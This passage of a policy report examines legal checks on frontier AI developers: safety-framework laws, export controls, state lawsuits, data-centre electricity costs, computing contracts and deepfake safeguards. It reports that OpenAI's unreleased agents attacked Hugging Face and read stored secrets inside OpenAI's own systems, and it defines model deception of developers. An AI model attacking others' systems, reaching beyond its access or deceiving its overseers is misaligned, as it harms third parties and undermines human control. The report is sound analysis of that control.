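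SB 53's central requirement is that the largest developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The attorney general can therefore enforce a policy that the company wrote itself. The company still chooses the framework's content and can weaken it, provided it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy both this law and the EU code.

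California also requires companies to send the state's emergency services office a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use only internally. This is useful because the models in the Hugging Face attack were unreleased. The duty to report "critical safety incidents" is much narrower than it sounds. These generally involve death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

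The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI might have had to report it under the clause on deception, but a lawyer could argue either way. The law took effect seven months earlier and was meant to address loss of control, yet it may not have covered the most notorious case.

Europe's rules are more likely to catch such a case, through a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models that the EU published in July 2025. Signing the code is the easiest way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, so Meta must prove its compliance by other means. For the most capable models, signatories must give an initial report of serious disruption to critical infrastructure within two days, of a serious cybersecurity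 breach within five, and of a death within ten. They must also send the EU's AI Office an account of each model's risks around the time of its release. The public doesn't normally see these accounts.

The penalties differ enormously. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, so California's maximum for one violation comes to

$1 million ÷ ($33.2 billion ÷ 273 days) ≈ 0.008 days,

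or about 12 minutes of revenue. Three per cent of the same nine months would be about $1 billion. The size of the fine isn't everything, because a state finding that a company broke its own safety framework would embarrass it and could support other lawsuits. But no one should expect $1 million to change a decision about a major model.

Only the EU's law lets a regulator take a model off the market. The European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that refuses. New York's legislature passed a rule against releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed it. The authorities in both American states can punish a company for not publishing, not reporting or not following its own plan, but these acts don't let them decide that a model is too dangerous to release.

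SB 53 and the EU rules are on the fourth step of the scale, since an attorney general or the Commission can enforce them. The Commission has had that power for only four months, and little is known about how it will use it. The RAISE Act will reach the same step in January. These laws barely cover the report's other subjects. The EU requires developers to document a model's known or estimated energy use, but only regulators can request the document. The EU act also requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose, in most settings, that the content is artificial, but it gives the person shown no direct remedy.

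Federal law had not displaced the state acts by June 2026, and there is no sign that it has since. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so only Congress or the courts can settle whether federal law displaces the state acts.

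OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks Congress for a national law and praises the laws of California and New York, along with a similar Illinois measure, SB 315, as its basis. The national law would override state rules on the same risks but leave state laws on electricity, the environment and young people in place. It would add yearly independent audits and require the most capable models to undergo tests before release at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a launch, and a company could go ahead without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. The plan would change little about who can stop a model in the United States.

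### The three weeks when a government stopped two models

The US government has stopped a deployment under a law that Congress did not write for AI safety. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, described the result as a licensing system in practice.

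Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before certain technology reaches foreign countries or foreign nationals. A company that offers a model online worldwide cannot easily separate foreign users from Americans, so a restriction on foreign access can stop the whole service. The department can act much faster than it could through a lawsuit because it doesn't have to prove to a judge beforehand that the model is dangerous. In an industry that releases new models every few weeks, 19 days is a long time.

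On the maturity scale, the voluntary framework is only a promise, while the export-control power is on the top step because the government has used it and the company complied. But the power is a poor model for a public safeguard. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information, a technology news site. Without a published standard, a company can't know in advance what it must do, and the public can't tell whether officials are acting on a danger, a trade dispute or a grudge. The power also doesn't help against risks that arise inside a laboratory before any customer has access.

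### State attorneys general and the suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general have powers beyond those in the AI statutes, because consumer protection law applies to any business that deals with the public. In June 2026 a coalition of 42 attorneys general opened an investigation of OpenAI. Stan (2026) reports in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* that New York served a subpoena for documents on advertising, user engagement, consumer and health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and internal policies. OpenAI replied that it took the concerns seriously and would engage constructively.

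A state can demand documents and go to a judge if the company refuses, while an evaluator can only ask for them. The demand alone doesn't guarantee much, as California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, found with the September subpoena.

Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states sued on October 14. According to Tech Policy Press, a news site on technology and democracy, the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

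These suits concern what OpenAI told the public. A state usually has to show only that a company's statements were likely to mislead consumers, while families who sue over a suicide have the harder task of showing that the chatbot caused it. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. If a state wins, consumer protection laws generally allow a judge to order a company to change its conduct, pay civil penalties and return money to customers.

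California sued OpenAI over its handling of its own models on November 16, the same day the company announced its four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Attorney General Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner, but that is not an admission that it broke the law.

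The legal basis will matter a great deal. Under California's unfair competition law, a court can impose up to $2,500 for each violation. If the judge counted each of the 80 incidents once, the total would be

80 × $2,500 = $200,000,

though courts sometimes count violations by the number of people affected, which could produce a far larger sum. The same law allows the judge to order a company to stop an unlawful practice. Public nuisance, the other claim in reports of the suit, covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with a right shared by the public, and a court can order the defendant to remove the danger. Such an order could dictate how OpenAI isolates and monitors its tests, something no other outsider in this section except the European Commission can plausibly require.

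Courts have disagreed about how far nuisance law extends beyond traditional subjects such as pollution and blocked roads. California used it successfully against former makers of lead paint, who settled for $305 million in 2019. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a lawful product. The lead paint case is the more relevant precedent because it comes from California. But the paint was in people's homes, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked a few companies' computers, so Bonta will have to explain which public right the attacks interfered with.

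Bonta might have had a firmer basis in the 2025 memorandum between California and the OpenAI Foundation. Not For Private Gain argues that the memorandum's commitments cover decisions such as how quickly to resume training and testing after a partial fix.

The lawsuits are on the fourth step. Attorneys general have begun to use their powers, but no court has ruled, and the parties could settle on terms that last for years. None of the reported claims concerns data centres or the imitation of a real person's face or voice. Nuisance law could apply more easily to a data centre than to a rogue agent, since it has covered noise, fumes and damage to water supplies for centuries.

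### What stock-market disclosure adds

A company that sells shares to the public must disclose facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. If its prospectus contains a serious falsehood, buyers can recover their losses from the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. After listing, it must publish yearly and quarterly reports and disclose a significant cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is significant. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, SpaceX and now Anthropic must follow these rules. OpenAI will have to follow them when it lists, and its prospectus will have to describe the major lawsuits and investigations against it.

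The test for disclosure is importance to investors, so companies can leave out much of what matters to other people. If OpenAI had been a listed company in July 2026, when its agents read stored secrets inside its own systems, it would have had to consider whether the event was significant. But it could have argued with some confidence that it was not, because the business was so large and had not lost much money or many customers. METR's finding about Anthropic raises a similar problem. Faster progress is good for sales, so if a company understates how fast its AI is accelerating its own research, investors may not mind and may have no losses to recover.

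This check is strongest for investors, who have sued over misleading disclosures for decades. Everyone else benefits only by reading the disclosures. That benefit is considerable for infrastructure, because shareholders want to know about long contracts for chips, buildings and power. Anthropic disclosed its computing and infrastructure commitments because it was selling stock, and no safety law had required it to publish the figure.

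## Electricity, water and computing contracts: who carries the cost and the risk

Investors can read in a prospectus how much Anthropic has promised to pay for chips and buildings. Households on the same power grid as those buildings get no such document, and they pay their share of the cost through electricity bills that don't mention data centres.

### How a data centre reaches other people's bills

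A large data centre can use as much electricity as a city and usually needs new lines and substations. The local utility builds them and adds the cost, plus a return for its shareholders, to the total that state regulators let it recover from customers. Regulators then divide that total among households, businesses and industry, often by each group's share of demand at peak hours. If a data centre pays less than the cost it causes, other customers make up the difference, and they also pay for the unused lines and substations if it closes early or never opens.

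New data centres also raise the price of the power itself. In a wholesale market, the most expensive plant needed at a given moment sets the price paid to all plants. Demand from a new data centre brings costlier plants into use, so all buyers pay more for electricity they would have bought anyway.

Some grids also hold a capacity auction, which pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. PJM Interconnection, the largest US grid operator, runs the biggest auction, which covers 13 states and Washington, DC. Every winning plant receives the auction price, so a small shortage can add billions of dollars to the total cost.

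A large new customer can also push bills down, because much of a grid's cost is fixed and is spread over more sales. Whether bills rise or fall depends on whether this effect is larger than the one pushing them up.

### Estimates of the price effect

Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's market, reruns each auction without the data centres' demand and attributes the difference in cost to them. Over four auctions, that difference was $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion in total charges, or 46%, according to Utility Dive. In the July 2026 auction, it was $6.3 billion of $16.4 billion. A temporary price cap held down the July total, which PJM estimated by simulation would have been roughly $29.7 billion without the cap, Power Magazine reported.

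Those charges have begun to reach bills. Data centres accounted for $10.48 of the $116.53 that a megawatt-hour of wholesale power cost in PJM in the first seven months of 2026, according to Utility Dive (2026). For a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month, full pass-through would add

0.9 MWh × $10.48 ≈ $9.40 a month.

The figure covers capacity only. It leaves out whatever data centres added to the price of energy and transmission.

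In the December 2025 auction, about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion in costs attributed to data centres was for unbuilt projects that could open by the delivery year, Utility Dive reported. Developers often ask several utilities for power for a single project, so forecasts can count the same project more than once. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) attributes $47 billion of costs to such forecasts in its headline, but that was the total cost of three auctions. The monitor's figure for forecast data centres was $21.3 billion.

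The monitor's method assigns the full cost of a shortage to the newest customers. High prices should attract new power plants, and the shortage would be much cheaper if those plants were built quickly. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a staff report for New Jersey's utility regulator, found that obstacles outside the market keep new supply from arriving at the speed and scale required. PJM expects its summer peak demand to grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 in 2030. Data centres set off the price rise, but slow construction made it this costly, and much of the money goes to the owners of existing plants.

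Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, found the opposite for the country as a whole. Two of the three work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities largely fund. Developers may choose states where power is cheap, which would make data centres look harmless. To address this, they used the length of the interstate highways planned for each state in 1947. Fibre-optic cables mostly follow those highways, so states with more planned highway attracted more data centres for reasons unrelated to today's electricity prices. They estimate that a 10% increase in data-centre capacity lowered average residential prices by about 0.4%, and that growth from 2019 to 2024 lowered the average customer's rates by 6%.

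The highway measure is a fairly weak predictor of where data centres went, although Watten and colleagues used a statistical test that allows for this. The period studied is a more important limitation, because their data stop in 2024 and the first of PJM's expensive auctions took effect in June 2025. They also caution that the result may not apply to a grid short of turbines and transformers, or to much larger AI facilities. The results also vary by region. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a consultancy's review, identifies PJM as the exception in a national study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and cites a Georgia Tech paper that found a small average increase in some counties after a first data centre arrived.

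The most detailed estimate for the coming years covers Texas, which has no capacity auction. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models the state's grid in 2030 with all 371 announced data-centre projects running, with a total demand of 38.9 gigawatts. Residential costs from May to October rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $16 a month for a home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. The increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents across five years of weather data. Developers will probably not build every announced project, but with a quarter of the demand, the wholesale part of the increase is still about 60% as large.

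Wholesale prices caused 68% of the Texas increase, and charges for new transmission caused 32%. Letting developers build gas plants beside the data centres cut the total to 0.92 cents, mostly by lowering wholesale prices. A safeguard that makes data centres pay only for their own wires would therefore leave most of the cost with other customers.

### The large-load tariff

A large-load tariff is an electricity price schedule that commits very large customers to pay for capacity built for them. AEP Ohio, a utility that serves the fast-growing data-centre cluster around Columbus, has one of the best known. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio ordered it in July 2025, adopting a settlement between the utility and the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and others (PUCO, 2025).

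The terms apply to new data centres above 25 megawatts and to existing ones that expand by more than that. According to a client alert from the law firm Vorys, the minimum monthly charge applies to up to 85% of a customer's contracted capacity, up from 65%. Customers without strong credit ratings and ample cash must post more collateral. A data centre has up to four years to build up its demand, and the contract runs for at least eight years after that.

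Suppose a company reserves 500 megawatts and uses only 200. It must pay for

0.85 × 500 = 425 megawatts.

Under the old 65% minimum, the utility would have billed for 325 megawatts. At an invented price of $8 per kilowatt a month, the customer would pay $3.4 million a month under the 85% minimum, $2.6 million under the old one, and $1.6 million if the utility billed only for actual use. Others would still bear the cost of the remaining 75 megawatts of unused capacity. AEP describes the minimum as 85% of the "energy" a customer subscribes to, but the charge depends on reserved capacity, not on electricity consumed.

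AEP Ohio said its queue of data-centre projects fell from more than 30 gigawatts to about 13 once the tariff required customers to commit money. That is good evidence that many requests were speculative, and the utility would otherwise have had to plan for them.

The AEP Ohio tariff has two limits. First, utilities typically recover the cost of a transmission line over about 40 years, but the contract lasts only about 12. Second, AEP Ohio is a wires company, and Ohioans buy their power through a competitive market, so the tariff does not address the PJM capacity price. In Virginia, where the utility Dominion owns power plants, regulators approved a broader rate class in November 2025. From 2027, customers of 25 megawatts or more must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of their contracted wires capacity and 60% of their generation capacity.

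Technology companies opposed the Ohio terms. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta proposed an alternative that would have shifted more costs onto households, according to the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026). News From The States reports that their plan had a 50-megawatt threshold, lower minimum payments, an easier exit and no special category for data centres. Manufacturers also objected to the terms. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) repeats its expert's warning of several billion dollars in new costs to customers, and notes that AEP credits contractual minimums with raising its revenue. The association has a commercial interest, but it is right that a guaranteed payment protects the utility's shareholders as well as other customers. Households benefit only if regulators use the money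 to lower other customers' rates.

### Federal and state rules on connecting

There is no single national rule. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale markets, while the states regulate retail prices and local wires. In October 2025 the Energy Department asked FERC to consider a rule for connecting large loads, according to the FERC explainer. On June 18, 2026, the commission instead sent separate orders to six regional grid operators, including PJM (FERC (2026)).

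FERC's orders require each grid operator to justify its existing rules or propose better ones. Willkie's *FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads* (2026), a law firm's analysis, compares the orders to proceedings that have produced workable terms one company at a time with limited litigation. Hissom, a utility consultant, expects customers above 20 megawatts to bear more of the cost of upgrades and sees building beside power plants as a main strategy. Most of Texas is outside FERC's jurisdiction because its grid is largely separate.

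When a data centre is built beside a new power plant, as in the Texas model, the plant adds supply. If the data centre instead takes over the output of an existing plant, it leaves less electricity for everyone else and may also avoid transmission charges. FERC addressed the second arrangement in a December 2025 order about PJM. That order will probably influence other regions, according to Akin's *FERC Clears the Way for Co-Location*.

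Oregon's POWER Act of 2025 required regulators to put users above 20 megawatts in their own price class, with contracts of at least ten years. A Texas law passed the same year for loads of 75 megawatts or more requires developers to disclose duplicate requests for grid connection and lets the grid operator cut off newer large customers in an emergency. In April 2026, Maine's legislature passed a temporary statewide ban on large data centres, but the governor vetoed it.

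### Water, noise, tax relief and secrecy

Towns have their own powers, mainly over land use, water connections and local taxes. Cooling a data center by evaporating water takes less electricity, while closed-loop systems reuse the same water but generally need more power. A closed-loop system would therefore suit a town short of water but not a grid short of power, and usually only the company knows how much water and electricity its cooling uses.

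When a newspaper asked how much water Google's data centres used in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, the city sued to keep the figures secret, arguing that they were Google's trade secret. It dropped the case in December 2022, after about 13 months, and released the figures, which showed that Google used more than a quarter of the city's water. Confidentiality agreements with developers can also keep such information from the public. Officials who sign them may know who owns a project or how much water it needs but be unable to tell the people who elected them.

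Local bargaining can produce enforceable obligations, though often under pressure. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, voted against rezoning farmland for a 1.4-gigawatt data centre intended for OpenAI and Oracle. The developer sued, and the township settled within weeks. The settlement provides about $14 million for fire services, farmland preservation and a community fund. It also limits noise and requires a closed-loop cooling system. A judge can enforce those terms, which puts them on the fourth step of the maturity scale. But the township accepted them because it could not afford to fight the lawsuit. That December, state regulators approved the power contracts without a full hearing, and the public versions were heavily redacted.

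States usually decide whether to grant tax relief. Virginia's sales-tax exemption for data centres cost the state about $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year, according to its legislature's audit commission. A town that approves a data centre may therefore gain property tax while the state gives up sales tax.

### Pledges to cover electricity costs

AI companies responded to the political backlash in early 2026 with promises. Watten and colleagues note that seven companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge in March: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic did not sign, although its own pledge in February was broader in one respect.

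| Pledge | What the company promises | Who checks it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, January 2026 | To ask utilities for rates high enough to cover its costs, replenish more water than it uses, and seek no local property-tax breaks | Microsoft | A state regulator, once the promise is in a tariff or contract |
| OpenAI, January 2026 | To pay its own way on energy at its Stargate data centres, with a plan for each site | OpenAI | The same |
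| Anthropic, February 2026 | To pay all grid-connection costs passed to consumers, bring new power online, and estimate and cover price effects until it does | Anthropic, with utilities and outside experts | The same |
| White House, March 2026 | To build, bring or buy new generation, pay for delivery upgrades, and pay whether or not the company uses the power | Nobody in particular | Nobody directly |

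Only Anthropic promised to cover rises in the price of power where new supply is not ready in time. The White House signatories promised new generation, which would help, but in the Texas model households still bear a cost of 0.92 cents even with new plants next to the data centres. "Paying our own way" can therefore mean covering only a company's own connection, or also covering its effect on the price its neighbours pay.

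None of the four pledges gets beyond the first step of the scale until a regulator or a contract makes it binding. A company's sincerity is easiest to judge by how it responds when a regulator proposes a binding rule. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta all signed the White House pledge, including its promise to pay for unused power, less than a year after they had opposed Ohio's tariff, which imposes the same obligation. They may have changed their minds, or they may prefer to negotiate the terms themselves.

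A large-load tariff binds the utility's customer. Anthropic mostly rents computing power, so that customer is usually a cloud company or a landlord, not Anthropic. Anthropic's pledge applies to data centres that partners develop for its use. For capacity it leases in existing buildings, it said only that it was exploring ways to deal with its effect on electricity prices.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis

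xAI opened its Colossus data centre in south-west Memphis in 2024, before the local grid could supply all the power it wanted, and made up the difference with gas turbines on trailers. By spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal nonprofit, had counted as many as 35 from the air. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and the nearby neighbourhood of Boxtown already had industrial pollution and high rates of respiratory illness.

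xAI had no air permit for them. The county health department took the view that turbines did not need one if they stayed in one place for less than a year. In June 2025 the civil rights organisation NAACP, represented by the law center, gave formal notice that it would sue under the Clean Air Act. About two weeks later the county issued a permit for 15 turbines, valid until January 2027, with limits on emissions. Residents' groups appealed, arguing that the county should have required a permit before the turbines ran at all. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency made clear in a new rule that turbines of this kind need permits even when operators call them temporary.

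By then the company had moved on to a second site just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where it ran 27 turbines without an air permit. Mississippi regulators approved 41 permanent turbines in March 2026, and the NAACP sued in federal court the next month.

Unlike company law, the Clean Air Act lets people who live near a polluter sue without owning shares, and a judge can order the polluter to stop. But plaintiffs must generally give 60 days' notice and a case takes months or years, while a new data centre can be running within weeks. Penalties go to the federal treasury. At the maximum of about $124,000 a day, one violation lasting a year would cost roughly $45 million. By comparison, Muppidi and Huang report in *Future in motion* that Anthropic alone has agreed to buy $120.5 billion of computing power from SpaceX, which owns xAI.

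As far as outsiders can tell, no internal check restrained xAI. The company had already given up its benefit-corporation status, and Musk controlled the board. The legal threat probably brought forward the Memphis permit and its emissions limits, but it did not stop xAI from repeating the approach a few miles away. In May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would take all the computing capacity of the original Colossus site. Anthropic's electricity pledge offers little for existing data centres like this one.

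### Anthropic's computing commitments

Anthropic has roughly $900 billion in largely non-cancelable commitments running through 2045. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. Under a typical clause in its Amazon contract, Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036 and pay the difference if it uses less, according to Mint's *Explained*. Large-load tariffs also require minimum payments, but this clause protects a supplier.

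Some of the total is not firmly committed. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that an earlier draft of the prospectus described spending with xAI of up to $84.5 billion as largely cancelable with 90 days' notice. The Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts in that draft had no such provision.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimated that the company's five largest computing deals would cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers had delivered everything. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, so it has to grow by half to cover those five contracts, before salaries or other expenses. Revenue grew by more than that between the first and third quarters, so growth on that scale is possible, but it has slowed and the payments are fixed.

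The company is well funded in the short term. It had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and credit lines at the end of September, and expects to net about $117 billion from its listing and a sale of shares to suppliers. Together these would cover more than three years of payments at the current rate. The risk comes later, when the large contracts reach full size.

Many of the suppliers are also Anthropic's lenders or shareholders.

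| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to buy | Money or credit the supplier provides |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion of computing power | About $10 billion of stock bought at the listing, and up to $10 billion more on conditions |
| Amazon | $110 billion of computing power | $13 billion invested since 2023, and up to $15 billion of further financing |
| Broadcom | Long leases of chips and equipment | Up to $42 billion of notes to cover rent, about $1 billion of stock, and guarantees to other lenders |
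| Microsoft | $44.9 billion of computing power | Stock bought at the listing |
| AMD | Chips and capacity expected to exceed $20 billion | $2.5 billion of stock, and up to $2.5 billion more as chips arrive |
| SpaceX | $120.5 billion of computing power | None reported |

Suppliers have good commercial reasons to finance Anthropic, because they secure a customer and a share of its success. The financing also makes demand hard for outsiders to judge, because part of what Anthropic pays Amazon is money that Amazon invested in the company.

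Broadcom's notes are the most unusual arrangement. As Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains, an Anthropic subsidiary can pay its quarterly chip rent with notes in place of cash. Interest is 9% a year, or 13% on notes issued while Anthropic is in breach of certain conditions, and Anthropic adds it to the debt each quarter. Rent of $1 billion left unpaid for three years would grow to

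$1 billion × (1 + 0.09/4)¹² ≈ $1.31 billion,

or about $1.47 billion at the higher rate. The notes can also convert into shares, so if the business disappoints, existing stockholders lose part of their ownership as the debt grows.

### What is left unpaid if an AI company fails

In October 2026 a group of lenders agreed to provide $63 billion to a new company that will buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic. Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026) puts the senior loans at about 69% of the total. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom must cover the difference, up to about $43 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*.

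Suppose Anthropic defaults with $50 billion outstanding and the chips sell for $20 billion. Broadcom's guarantee brings the lenders up to 72.5% of the $50 billion, or $36.25 billion, so Broadcom pays $16.25 billion. The lenders lose the remaining $13.75 billion, and the holders of the junior debt, with Blackstone prominent among them, bear that loss first. The senior lenders should recover everything as long as Broadcom can pay.

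Broadcom also guaranteed up to $29 billion in an earlier $35 billion deal for Anthropic. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School points out that guarantees reduce the risk to each lender but concentrate it in the wider financial system. If AI companies failed, many would probably fail for the same reason, such as a fall in demand for AI, and the chips would lose value just when Broadcom's guarantees came due. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA adds that Google's specialised chips, which Broadcom produces, are harder than Nvidia's to lease to another customer.

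American bankruptcy law would spread the loss further, because a company that reorganises can reject contracts it no longer wants. The supplier can then claim damages, but as an unsecured creditor it may recover only a fraction. Landlords do worse than most, because the law caps their claim for future rent at the greater of one year's rent and the rent for 15% of the remaining term, up to three years' rent. The owner of a data centre with 13 years left on the lease could claim about two years of rent, regardless of how much it had borrowed to build it.

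If the owner also failed, the utility would have only its collateral and a claim in the owner's bankruptcy. Regulators would have to decide whether the utility's shareholders or its other customers paid for the idle lines. Households would be the last in this chain to bear the loss, and the only ones who never agreed to lend, invest or sell.

A failure might not look like this. Computing power was scarce in 2026, and a cloud company could have rented abandoned capacity to someone else fairly easily. The losses would be largest if a glut caused the failure, because the capacity would then be hard to rent out.

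### The dispute over government backing

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company wanted help from banks, private equity and perhaps government. She used the word "backstop", meaning a promise to cover losses, which would make loans to OpenAI cheaper. Critics took this as a request for taxpayers to insure the company's borrowing, and she retracted the word that evening.

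Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout and argued that if one company failed, others would take its place. OpenAI did acknowledge discussing loan guarantees for American chip factories. Days earlier, it had also written to the government asking it to extend a manufacturing tax credit to AI data centres.

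Tax credits and bailouts both move cost from the company to the public, but they are different, and people confused them in the argument. Altman's and Sacks's refusals do not bind anyone in a future crisis. Bankers also said before 2008 that they did not want public money. Lenders who suspect that the government would step in anyway will charge too little for risk, which makes the borrowing larger and a rescue harder to refuse.

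### What a wind-down plan would add

Congress dealt with a similar problem after the 2008 financial crisis. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the largest banks must regularly give regulators a plan, often called a living will, for failing in an orderly way without public money. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation can jointly reject a plan as not credible, then require more capital, restrict growth and eventually force a bank to sell businesses. They rejected five plans in April 2016. That December they barred Wells Fargo from opening new international units or buying nonbank companies until it fixed its plan. This safeguard is on the top step of the scale.

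No AI company has to write such a plan, under SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU's AI Act. One for Anthropic or OpenAI would need to cover at least these matters:

- which contracts the company would keep, reject or transfer, and how much cash it would need until then
- who would pay the electricity and building costs of half-used data centres, and how much collateral utilities hold
- who would control the models, and keep paying the staff who guard them, while a court decided what to sell
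- how hospitals, government agencies and other customers would move to another service

Banking has no equivalent to the problem of what happens to a failed AI company's models. A bankruptcy judge normally tries to raise as much money as possible for creditors, and the files that make up an advanced model could be the most valuable asset for sale. The government could block some foreign buyers under export controls and investment rules, but someone would still have to find a safe American buyer quickly, which would be much easier with a plan made beforehand.

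Banks are an imperfect comparison for AI companies. A bank can collapse over a weekend because depositors can withdraw their money in an afternoon, while an AI company with three years of cash would have more warning. Bank supervisors also have examiners who check a bank's living will, its plan for winding down if it fails, against the bank's records. Without similar examiners, an AI company's living will would rest on the company's own unverified claims.

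### Which directors are responsible

Audit committees oversee the accounts of listed companies, so at Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX they are the natural bodies to watch for commitments the company might not be able to meet. A $100 billion contract would normally go to the full board as well. Directors' duty of oversight probably covers dangers to the company's survival, which gives them a reason to ask whether a contract poses one.

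No law or listing rule assigns electricity prices, water or noise to a board committee. Microsoft's environmental, social and public policy committee comes closest to covering them. At OpenAI, neither the Safety and Security Committee nor the Foundation's vetoes cover data centres or computing contracts. At Anthropic, the trust elects most of the directors who approve such contracts, so the trustees could in principle choose someone who knows power markets.

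## Faces and voices: consent, removal and liability

Anyone can upload a photograph of someone else to a generator and so use that person's likeness, meaning a recognisable face, body or voice. People whose faces appear in generated videos usually have no regulator comparable to the one that reviews what electricity customers pay, and many never learn that the video exists. The general AI safety laws offer little help, since they mostly address catastrophes.

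### From a photograph to a takedown

In a service built on consent, a person records their face and voice, the service confirms that the recording shows the account holder, and the person chooses who may use their likeness. Software then checks each request, makes the video and marks it as artificial. If the person shown wants a shared video removed, they have to find it, complain and wait for a platform to take it down.

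| Stage | What can fail | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | A user uploads someone else's photograph, so the person shown never takes part | Usually only the company |
| Proof of identity | Fake or borrowed footage passes for a live person | Security researchers, by attacking the check |
| Permission settings | The owner allows strangers in without foreseeing what they will make | The owner, if the service shows them every video |
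| Generation | A reworded request gets past the filters, or the company sets them too loosely | An outside tester with access to the filters |
| Labelling | Someone strips the watermark | Anyone with a published video |
| Distribution | Copies spread to sites the company does not control | Each platform and its regulator |
| Complaint | The person has no account or cannot find the form | A regulator, by sending test complaints |
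| Removal | The platform deletes one copy and leaves others, or deletes a lawful video | A regulator or court with access to the platform's records |

Identity checks protect people only if a service applies them to every likeness. If it also accepts ordinary photographs, it has to take the uploader's word that the person pictured consented.

Filters at the generation stage catch most abuse but not all. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), a safety report on the company's first public video generator, describes a test of about 200 requests for nudity or suggestive material that broke the company's rules. The filters stopped 97.59% of them, so about five got through. At that rate, a million such requests would produce about 24,000 forbidden videos. The test was small and the filters have changed since, but even a low failure rate produces a lot of abuse on a popular service.

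Labels are either visible watermarks or provenance metadata, which is hidden information in the file that records where it came from. Most companies use a metadata standard called C2PA, but a screen recording does not keep the metadata. Even when a label survives, it only identifies the video as fake, which is little comfort to a person depicted in a sexual one.

### Sora 2 and its changing rules

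On September 30, 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that makes short videos with sound, and an app for sharing them. The app's "cameo" feature let users put themselves into videos after recording a short clip of their face and voice, which also verified their identity. They could keep the cameo to themselves or let particular people, mutual followers or everyone use it, and they could withdraw permission later. Under OpenAI's rules, living people therefore had to opt in before anyone could use their likeness.

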